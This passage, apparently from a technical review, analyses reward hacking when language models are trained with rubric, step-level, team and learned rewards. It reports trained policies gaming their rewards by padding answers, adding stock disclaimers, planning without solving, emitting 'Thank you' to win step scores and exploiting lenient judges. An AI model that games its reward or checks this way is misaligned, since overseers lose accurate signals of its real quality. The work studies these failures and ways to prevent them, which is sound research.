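The whole-list score did less damage than the sum in every run of the smaller model. This contradicts the simple form of the hypothesis, which predicts more shortcuts from a holistic reward than from an additive one. However, the whole-list judge still read the checklist, so the comparison is between two uses of the same criteria and does not show how a judge with no criteria would do. Nobody measured the ruggedness of these rewards either.

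The table also shows no particular advantage for strict conjunction. ProRubric does about as well with partial credit as with all-or-nothing credit, and the whole-list score has no formal conjunction. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out, in all the better rewards no criterion earns its points separately.

The controls for other explanations vary in strength. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness, but the answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. This rules out the last few thousand characters as the cause more clearly than length in general. In a separate comparison, ProRubric and the policy trained on the sum both had a limit of 2,048 tokens, and the judge preferred ProRubric's medical answers in 83% of the pairs it could decide.

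In the run with new weights, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave needless tests a negative weight. This did not help, but tripling may have been too little. Under the rule that the push on a behaviour is proportional to its weight times its variation, a behaviour with a base rate of 1% needed about 25 times the weight of an easy one to get an equal push.

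A *KL penalty* penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model. With the summed reward, a weak penalty reduced the gain in coverage without restoring appropriateness, and a strong one restored most of the appropriateness by preventing most of the learning. With the weak penalty, ProRubric did better than the sum, reaching 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage with answers of about 4,900 characters.

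The training data do not appear to be the cause, since ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection raised appropriateness to 66.3. Each example had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so mild selection on such a score is compatible with good answers.

### How grouping changes what a criterion earns

As the medical example with two behaviours showed, a conjunctive reward pays more for a rare behaviour than for an easy one. For a group of any size, suppose an answer meets each criterion j with probability pⱼ, independently of the others. The expected reward from the group is its share of the weight times the product of these probabilities, so criterion i pays

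(group's share of the weight) × (product of the other pⱼ in the group)

Suppose a reward has three criteria worth one point each, and the policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time each and a critical one 20% of the time. If the points are summed, meeting any one criterion adds 1 to the reward. If the three criteria are instead grouped, so that the policy gets three points only when it meets all of them, and it meets each independently, then meeting the critical criterion adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 on average, and meeting either easy one adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.54.

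This shift towards the missing criterion depends on the rest of the group being nearly complete. If the policy met the two easier criteria only 30% of the time, the critical one would pay 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27, about a quarter of what it pays in the sum. In general, a group of m equally weighted criteria pays more for one of them than the sum does only if the others all hold together with probability above 1/m. The table shows how quickly this condition becomes hard to meet:

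| Criteria in the group | Probability each needs for the group to pay more than the sum | Chance that all hold if each has probability 0.3 | Chance of at least one success in eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 9% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.24% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.0006% | 0.005% |

If ten criteria are each met independently with probability 0.3, about six answers in a million meet all ten. A run of 300 steps with 512 answers per step produces 153,600 answers, so it would contain about one success. Nearly every set of eight answers would tie at zero on this group of criteria, and GRPO would learn nothing about the group from those sets. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the planted word likewise spread fastest when the visible reward required every check to pass.

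An all-or-nothing group, however, creates a plateau rather than a valley. With two criteria, meeting neither or only one scores 0 and meeting both scores 1. The interaction is ε = 1, but it is not sign epistasis, because meeting another criterion never lowers the score. On the plateau, a strict adaptive walk stops and gradient training has only a very small gradient to follow.

With the whole checklist in a single ProRubric group, between 63% and 66% of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards, so the policy could still learn from about a third of the sets. If 30 independent criteria each held 80% of the time, all would hold in about one answer in 800, and only about 1% of the sets would contain a success. The actual share is much higher, so either the criteria tend to hold together or the judge overlooks some of them when it reads one long description. The loss of signal from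 sets with identical rewards may explain why the single group had lower coverage than several groups.

### Where grouping falls short

ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still 17 points below the untrained model's, so by this measure its policy also hacks the reward, though less. One reason is that ProRubric still sums the scores of its groups. An answer that misses the emergency group can earn points for possible causes and clear communication, so adding material raises the reward. ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters, more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

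The researchers describe the result as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the specific requirements. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's medical answers over the untrained model's in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

The pattern also varies by subject. The researchers trained separate policies for four subjects and scored each on 200 prompts using the same four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, avoiding unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

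| Subject | Change from the untrained model, sum | Change from the untrained model, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Changing only the aggregation made a clear difference in dialogue, as in medicine, but much less in science. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring the whole list improved on the sum by at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric improved on it by 7.5. ProRubric's rewritten descriptions seem to matter here, because science criteria often require a derivation, such as finding a threshold energy from conservation laws, and a judge may struggle to assess several of these from a pasted list.

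It is also more debatable whether the science answers are worse. On half of the science prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred answers from the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 blind comparisons, even though it gave them lower appropriateness scores. Those answers did slightly better at addressing the main request but failed far more often for unhelpful or repeated material. GPT-5.6-luna, however, preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the research literature, the model trained on the sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for ProRubric.

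Climbing an additive reward clearly helped in writing. The researchers don't settle on a reason, but they suggest that writing policies may work new material into a text instead of appending it. In an edit test before training, merely naming a checklist item raised the reward substantially in medicine but not detectably in writing or science. The rubrics also differ between subjects. Science questions have about 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while questions in the other subjects have 27 to 32, all with positive weights. With only four subjects, the data cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

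### When the judge credits half a criterion

All these rewards depend on the judge applying the criteria as written. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often the judge fails to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies judged the same answers on the same criteria, but their judgments were not used in training.

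Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three reference judges rejected. They call this share the *exploitation rate*. Because it counts only newly credited criteria, errors present before training do not inflate it.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
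| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the policies' newly gained credit was false. On HealthBench, a separate test, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Exploitation under the weak judge also rose in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy did not prevent it.

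Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types of failure:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion, for example by listing fewer items than it required.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without its required explanation.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related concept or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim.

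The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting a response that met only one of two required conditions.

This error changes the landscape. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend both a scan and a blood test. If the judge enforces it, only an answer with both halves scores 1, and the interaction is ε = 1. If the judge gives full credit for the scan alone, the blood test no longer affects the score, so ε is 0 and the interaction that the rubric's author intended is gone. If the judge accepts either half, ε is −1, and each half raises the score only when the other is missing. The policy climbs the landscape set by the judge's verdicts, which may be more nearly additive than the rubric's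 wording suggests.

ProRubric has the same vulnerability, because each of its groups is a large compound criterion and the judge gives it a single verdict. The judge could instead give a separate verdict on each part of a group, and a program could give credit only if all of them are positive. That would prevent the judge from passing over part of a group, but the answer would lose credit for the whole group if the judge mistakenly rejected one part.

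Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. A smaller gap means that the policy's default writing is closer to what it writes with the rubric. The gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the reference judges' scores stopped rising, and it tracked those scores with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. But the reference judges used the same rubric, so the warning sign is untested on faults that the rubric omits.

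### What the rubrics leave out

Using a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same kind of judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not use it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

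Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts to find out why. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check for errors or undesirable content carried 8.6%. This makes sense, because an author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead. During training, answers met more criteria of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

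Safety disclaimers gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual claims started at a similar level, 21.1%, but reached only 33.7%, so base rates don't explain the difference. A disclaimer is a single habit that suits almost every medical question, while each factual claim requires different knowledge. Brevity, which earned points quickly in the mathematics runs, is a similar habit.

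These are correlations, and each configuration had only one training run. They fit the explanation that criteria were missing, but the ProRubric controls show that aggregation matters even when the criteria stay the same. Another experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that both explanations are partly right. It added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and gave it between a sixth and a third of the total weight. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' test, so the increases show how much a designer can gain by knowing in advance what the rubric lacks. Even so, both scores stayed below the untrained model's 54.1.

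### Prerequisites, dropout and attacks

An alternative to all-or-nothing groups is to state which criteria depend on which. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a language model to draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training. For example, credit for using evidence depends on the answer being factually grounded. The reward then multiplies the judge's score for a criterion by a factor for each of its prerequisites:

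q + (1 − q)λ

Here q is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit an answer keeps if the prerequisite fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. Factual grounding is a strong prerequisite for use of evidence, so an answer that scores 0.9 for evidence but only 0.1 for grounding gets 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.25, for evidence. When all criteria have positive weights, meeting one more never lowers the reward, so the interactions this method adds don't create valleys.

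Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 66.4 on medical, writing and legal benchmarks when trained with the plain sum and 72.6 when trained with the graph. Human raters preferred the graph-trained model's answers in 73% of comparisons, excluding ties. On the medical benchmark, a randomly rewired graph did slightly worse than the sum, so the specific dependencies mattered.

Strict gating, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, averaged 64.0, below the sum. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy judges, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite can remove valid credit for everything that depends on it. Strictness does not always hurt, since the grouped criteria in the ProRubric controls did better than the sum. Each of those groups relied on a single verdict, with no chain of prerequisites through which errors could spread. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria and keeping the sum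 gave about half of the graph's improvement, averaged over two models.

Rubric Dropout keeps the summed reward but, at each step, drops a random share of a prompt's criteria, usually 30% to 50%, and scores all answers to that prompt on the rest. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check progress. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The stronger judge's score still declined with dropout, falling 16.4 points from its peak in science, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

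Dropout's benefit may come from the noise it adds to each answer's advantage. On average, removing a fraction f of the criteria multiplies every answer's advantage by 1 − f, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Criteria that are easy to satisfy therefore keep their relative weight, and the landscape is still additive. But the noise affects some answers more than others. Suppose two answers each score 10 points above the average of their set, one through a single criterion worth 10 points and the other through ten criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being absent, the first answer's lead varies with a standard deviation of 5 points and the second's with only 1.6. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut that relies on one criterion less consistently than a broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition, not as an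 established mechanism.

Duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria state the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. A method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ did worse than the unmodified sum, scoring 27.0% in medicine. This may be because those criteria already get the largest push under the pay-times-variation rule. Most settings had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

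Designers can also look for gaps before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write answers that meet every criterion but fail the task, and another to revise the rubric to catch them. In one example, the rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. But the reward is still the fraction of criteria met, so an answer can fail the new check and keep most of its score.

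## Rewards given for single steps or to single agents

A rubric splits the reward for an answer into criteria. Designers also split rewards over time, by scoring each step of a long task, and over agents, by scoring each member of a team. Researchers studied both kinds of split well before language models and found conditions under which a learner cannot earn more reward for single steps or agents by making the overall result worse.

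### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the part that headed away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

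A loop of three places, A, B and C, illustrates the problem. From C, the program can continue to the goal, which is worth 5, or return to A. Rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, so the *discount factor* γ is 0.9. The table gives the reward for each step and the discounted total for each route from A.

| | Task reward alone | With a bonus of 1 per step forward | With a potential-based bonus |
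|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C to the goal | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total, straight to the goal | 4.05 | 5.95 | 4.05 |
| Total, circling forever | 0 | 7.01 | 0 |

The simple bonus makes circling the best policy. The last column uses a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this bonus for a step from s to s′:

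γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, the potentials are 0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 0 at the goal. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, because the potentials cancel along the route:

1. Suppose the policy visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the first bonus is worth γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the third γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).
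2. When we add these up, γΦ(s₁) cancels, then γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains.
3. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks the first of these terms to zero. If the task ends, the term is zero as long as every final state has potential 0.
4. The total bonus is therefore −Φ(s₀), whatever the policy does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

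Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any bonus that lacks this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for tasks without discounting, where the bonuses around any cycle must add up to zero. With discounting, a bonus that nearly has this form can still reward looping. If the designer used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and forgot the γ, each lap of the loop would still earn 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 = 0.28.

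The potentials don't have to be accurate. A poor choice can slow learning, but it cannot make circling worthwhile. Klassen suggests estimating the best future reward available from each state. In one of the original experiments, a program crossed a grid, receiving a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. The potential was minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, roughly the total reward still to come.

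The theorem shows that adding the bonus doesn't change which policies are best under the task reward, but the task reward can still differ from the true value. If a coding task rewards special-casing the tests, a potential-based bonus leaves that fault in place. The bonus can help the learner identify useful steps sooner, but it shifts the expected return of all policies equally, so every local peak and the valleys between them remain.

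### Scoring each step of reasoning

A *process reward model* scores each step of a language model's reasoning. Such models are used because rewarding only the final answer can encourage guessing and fabricated reasoning, as Wang and colleagues note. DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 (2025) but reported that the attempt was unsuccessful. Its reasons were that general reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps, that it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and that a learned judge invites reward hacking and takes substantial resources to retrain.

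Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame how trainers combine the scores. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards. Suppose an answer has two planning steps that score 0.9 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.8. Without discounting, the steps get credits of 1.0, 0.1 and −0.8. Training then makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, even though the answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a training example about rotating a complex number, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

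Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. In the example, all three steps get −0.8. The method approximates the minimum by multiplying each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). T is 0.1 in their runs, so the wrong calculation gets almost all the weight.

The minimum is a graded version of a conjunctive reward. Improving any step except the weakest adds nothing, so a long series of good steps cannot make up for a bad one. The minimum also stays within the range of a single step's score, while a sum can grow with every added step.

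Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps, and used it to train three base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they compared these rewards:

| Reward | Average on five mathematics benchmarks | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5 | |
| Sum of step scores | about 30 at step 80 | collapsed at step 25 |
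| Minimum of step scores | 48.3 | hacked at step 270 |
| Final answer only | 48.3 | stable |
| Minimum, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | stable |

The paper prints 49.3 for the minimum alone, but the five scores beside it average 48.3. On one benchmark, the runs with step scores reached the same accuracy as the run with final answers in about 30% as many training steps. The benchmark averages for the last three rewards come from the best saved checkpoint, so the minimum's 48.3 does not reflect the later hacking. Most of the mixed reward's lead also comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60%. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the mixed reward led the minimum by two points and tied with it on AMC23.

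This comparison strongly supports the minimum over the sum, because the sum failed so early and failed even with the answer checks added. It doesn't show that the minimum is safe. Suppose a process reward model gives these scores:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, then solves correctly | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Plans, then makes an error | 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
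| Plans six times and stops | 0.9 six times | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Writes one polite phrase | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Taking the minimum of the step scores removes the reward for padding, but it cannot penalise a missing step, so the policy can leave out a weak step to avoid a low score. A similar problem ended the runs that used only this minimum. The policy learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model gave such openings high scores because it scored each step without access to what followed.

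Cheng and colleagues introduced another hack when they subtracted the average step score from every step. Answers with more steps lost more, so the policy learned to write one very long step. Subtracting a baseline per token instead removed this incentive. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems did not guarantee stable training. When they doubled the weight on step scores, a run that combined them with these checks collapsed at training step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct.

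### Whether the sum is really at fault

Reviews published in 2026 mostly accept the argument against summing step rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a few high-scoring steps can compensate for wrong ones, and credits taking the minimum with suppressing this hack. However, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE with two process reward models. On Qwen2.5-7B the policy hacked both before training finished, so taking the minimum delays this kind of hacking but does not prevent it.

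Averaging the scores fails in a different way. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies split simple operations into many small steps to raise the share of steps that were correct. An answer with two correct steps and one wrong step scores 67%, but splitting the correct work into 19 steps raises that to 95%. Under another version of the reward, policies put the whole solution into a single step, which scored 100% if the judge accepted it. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), which trains a policy to number its steps, acknowledges that splitting can exploit its reward in the same way.

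*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, rating process rewards as harder to hack than rewards for final answers. It treats them as an application of potential-based shaping and suggests using the share of reasoning steps so far that are valid as the potential. Shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same would hold if the trainer rewarded only changes in that share and subtracted its final value at the end. A trainer that adds up raw step scores does neither, so ten valid but useless steps scored at 0.9 each add 9 to the sum.

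Adding up step rewards can be safe if each one measures the change in the chance of success instead of the quality of the step. Suppose the policy has a 40% chance of solving a problem. A good plan raises this to 50%, restating the plan leaves it there, and an error lowers it to zero. The step rewards are 0.1, 0 and −0.5, and their total is the final result minus the starting chance. Restating the plan earns nothing, however often the policy does it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Process Reward Learning that derives step rewards of this kind from the training objective. The total stays correct even if the estimates along the way are wrong, provided the last one is replaced by the actual result, because later steps cancel earlier errors.

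So the collapse Cheng and colleagues observed is evidence against summing raw scores, but not against summation in general. Taking the minimum is a workaround for scores that measure the wrong thing.

Agents that use tools show the same fault when designers add step scores to an outcome reward. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video using a process reward with a fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model went on calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. This closely resembles planning without solving, although the task and the judge were different.

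Step scores are still used: *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds them to the outcome signal when training agents. The scores come from a general-purpose model that outputs probabilities and needs no training for the task. The paper cites earlier evidence that purpose-built process reward models do worse than prompted language models on unfamiliar problems. A better judge gives fewer wrong scores, but a policy can still get just as much reward from steps that are correct but useless.

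### Rewards for members of a team

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA studied how to reward many learning agents so that together they maximise one overall score, G. They wanted each agent's reward to be *factored* and to have high *learnability*. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines a reward as factored if the overall system benefits whenever the reward increases. A reward has high learnability if it depends strongly on the agent's own action and only weakly on everyone else's.

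If every agent's reward is G itself, the rewards are perfectly factored, but learnability is poor in a large team. Suppose 100 agents each add 0 or 1 to G at random. One agent's action changes G by 1, while the actions of the other 99 make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the difference between the two actions' average rewards reached two standard errors.

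A *difference reward* keeps the alignment and removes much of this noise:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by a fixed one)

The second term does not depend on agent i's action. Any change in that action therefore changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount, which makes the reward factored. In the team of 100, the contributions of the other 99 agents cancel, so one trial of each action is enough.

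Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, give an example with two agents and two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 1 is heading for the 10. Agent 2 can take that token first or go the other way and take the 5:

| Agent 2's choice | Agent 2 collects | Agent 1 collects | G | G without agent 2 | Agent 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
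| Takes the 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

If agent 2's reward is the value of its own tokens, it takes the 10 and the team loses 5. If it is given a difference reward instead, it gets zero for taking the 10, because agent 1 would have collected that token anyway, so it gets more by taking the 5.

Tumer and Agogino also tested teams of 40 and 100 agents on larger grids. When the valuable tokens lay in one corner, agents rewarded only for the tokens they collected themselves crowded there and did worse than agents that moved at random. Agents that all received G learned slowly, especially in the larger team. Difference rewards worked far better than either. When medium-value tokens surrounded the best ones, agents with the selfish reward did much better than before, because even when they crowded toward the best tokens, they picked up useful ones on the way. The harm from an unfactored reward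 depends on how often the agents' interests conflict.

Difference rewards also apply to landscapes, because each choice in a landscape can be treated as an agent. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* applies this idea to search problems. In an NK landscape, the difference reward for one choice cancels every contribution that does not depend on that choice, leaving K + 1 of the N contributions on average. When K is small, the signal stays clear no matter how many choices there are.

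In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert had each agent decide whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set. The aim was for the devices' errors to cancel. With 1,000 devices, a difference reward that compared each agent's action with its average action led to an error up to 20 times smaller than that of a greedy search, which generated new selections and kept any that improved the result. Computing such rewards takes extra work, because the designer needs to know what G would have been if an agent had acted differently. For a team of language models, that could mean running the task again without one of them.

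A factored system can still get stuck at a local peak of G, where no agent can raise its own reward alone and no single change raises G. Suppose one agent has to repair the routine that writes dates and another the routine that reads them. Either agent loses reward by going first, just as a single adaptive walk would. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine difference rewards with potential-based shaping in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Like difference rewards, shaping does not change where the agents can get stuck, but it can affect which of these points they reach.

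### Safe rewards keep the valleys

A local reward is safe when nothing that raises it can lower the score of the whole. The same condition applies to the bicycle, the reasoning steps and the tokens. A separately scored rubric criterion fails this condition if a model can meet the criterion by adding text that makes the answer worse.

Making the reward small or frequent is no substitute. In the three-place loop, suppose the bonus for each step forward is only 0.01, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps without discounting. Going straight to the goal earns 5.02, while circling until time runs out collects the bonus 667 times and earns 6.67.

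The condition also exposes a conflict in the original hypothesis. Rewarding the two halves of the date repair separately would remove the valley, but the first half breaks the program, so a reward that makes this step attractive raises the proxy while the program gets worse. To lead a strict adaptive walk across any valley, a designer has to reward at least one step that lowers the overall score. The temporary loss is worthwhile if the search completes the repair, but the designer has created a hack if the search stops halfway or finds a way to collect the reward repeatedly.

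One compromise is to reward intermediate steps early in training and then stop. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* reduced the weight on its process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. This avoided the late decline in the outcome reward, but the average score on three types of task was only slightly higher than with training on outcomes alone (0.568 compared with 0.559).

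## Single overall scores and pass-or-fail tests

Rubrics, step scores and difference rewards divide a reward into parts. Many training runs instead score the whole output with one number, either a grade from a reward model or judge, or a pass-or-fail result from a test. Designers often assume that these single scores are easier to exploit than rewards divided into parts.

### The argument from compression

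In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues argue that single scores lose information while surface features such as verbosity and deferential formatting, which they call "survivor features", still count. They name this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), adds that a holistic score doesn't show what to improve. If both surveys are right, a policy can trade accuracy for polish without losing reward.

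The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Wang and colleagues collect many cases of padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning under single scores, but they don't show that a split reward would have done better in the same runs. Chen and colleagues cite work in which checklists outperformed scalar reward models. That work is more about the quality of the results than about hacking, and a checklist also gives the judge information that a reward model lacks.

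Summing criteria also compresses the verdicts, because GRPO receives only the total. With 30 equally weighted criteria, about a billion combinations of verdicts produce only 31 possible totals, and 155 million of those combinations total 15. Wang and colleagues also apply their hypothesis to pass-or-fail tests, so it predicts some hacking under every common reward but doesn't rank the rewards. In the medical experiment that held the criteria fixed, one score for the whole list did less damage than the sum.

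### Why reward models pay for length

A learned reward model gets its score from comparisons. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers, and training adjusts the score r until it predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The score only has to predict the choice, whatever the reason for it. If better answers in the data tend to be longer, length helps predict the choice even when nobody cares about length.

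Suppose people judge quality alone, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The reward model perceives quality with a random error as large as the spread of quality itself. With quality and length both measured in standard deviations, the best linear estimate of quality is then

0.43 × perceived quality + 0.29 × length

If the error is twice as large, the weights become 0.16 and 0.42, so a model that measures quality less accurately relies more on length. This is the best estimate available on the comparison data, but it fails when a policy learns to add length without adding quality. The formula is a weighted sum with no valleys, so neither the reliance on length nor the failure depends on ruggedness.

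*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same tendency in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models and models held closer to their starting point extrapolated more from simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the true value from falling and may have made the problem worse, which suggests that length was not the only such feature.

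### The rise and fall of the true value

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements of how far a policy can raise a learned score. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' gold scores.

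They measured a policy's distance from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs, in units called nats. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they fitted two curves to the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

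α sets the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data well, not because they followed from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

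Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the early part of such a curve:

1. Multiply the probability of each output by e^(tr), where r is its proxy score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a given KL divergence, this raises the average proxy score as much as possible.
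2. When t is small, average true quality J rises by t · Cov(J, r), and the KL divergence is t²σᵣ²/2, where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the proxy score.
3. Eliminating t gives a gain of √(2 · KL) · Cov(J, r)/σᵣ.

With a correlation of 0.5 between proxy and quality, moving 0.1 nats therefore raises quality by about 0.22 standard deviations. The next term in the formula is proportional to the KL divergence itself. It depends partly on whether outputs with extreme proxy scores are unusually good or bad, which a correlation doesn't capture. Choi and colleagues tested their formula only up to 0.1 nats, so it accounts for the start of the rise in quality but not the fall.

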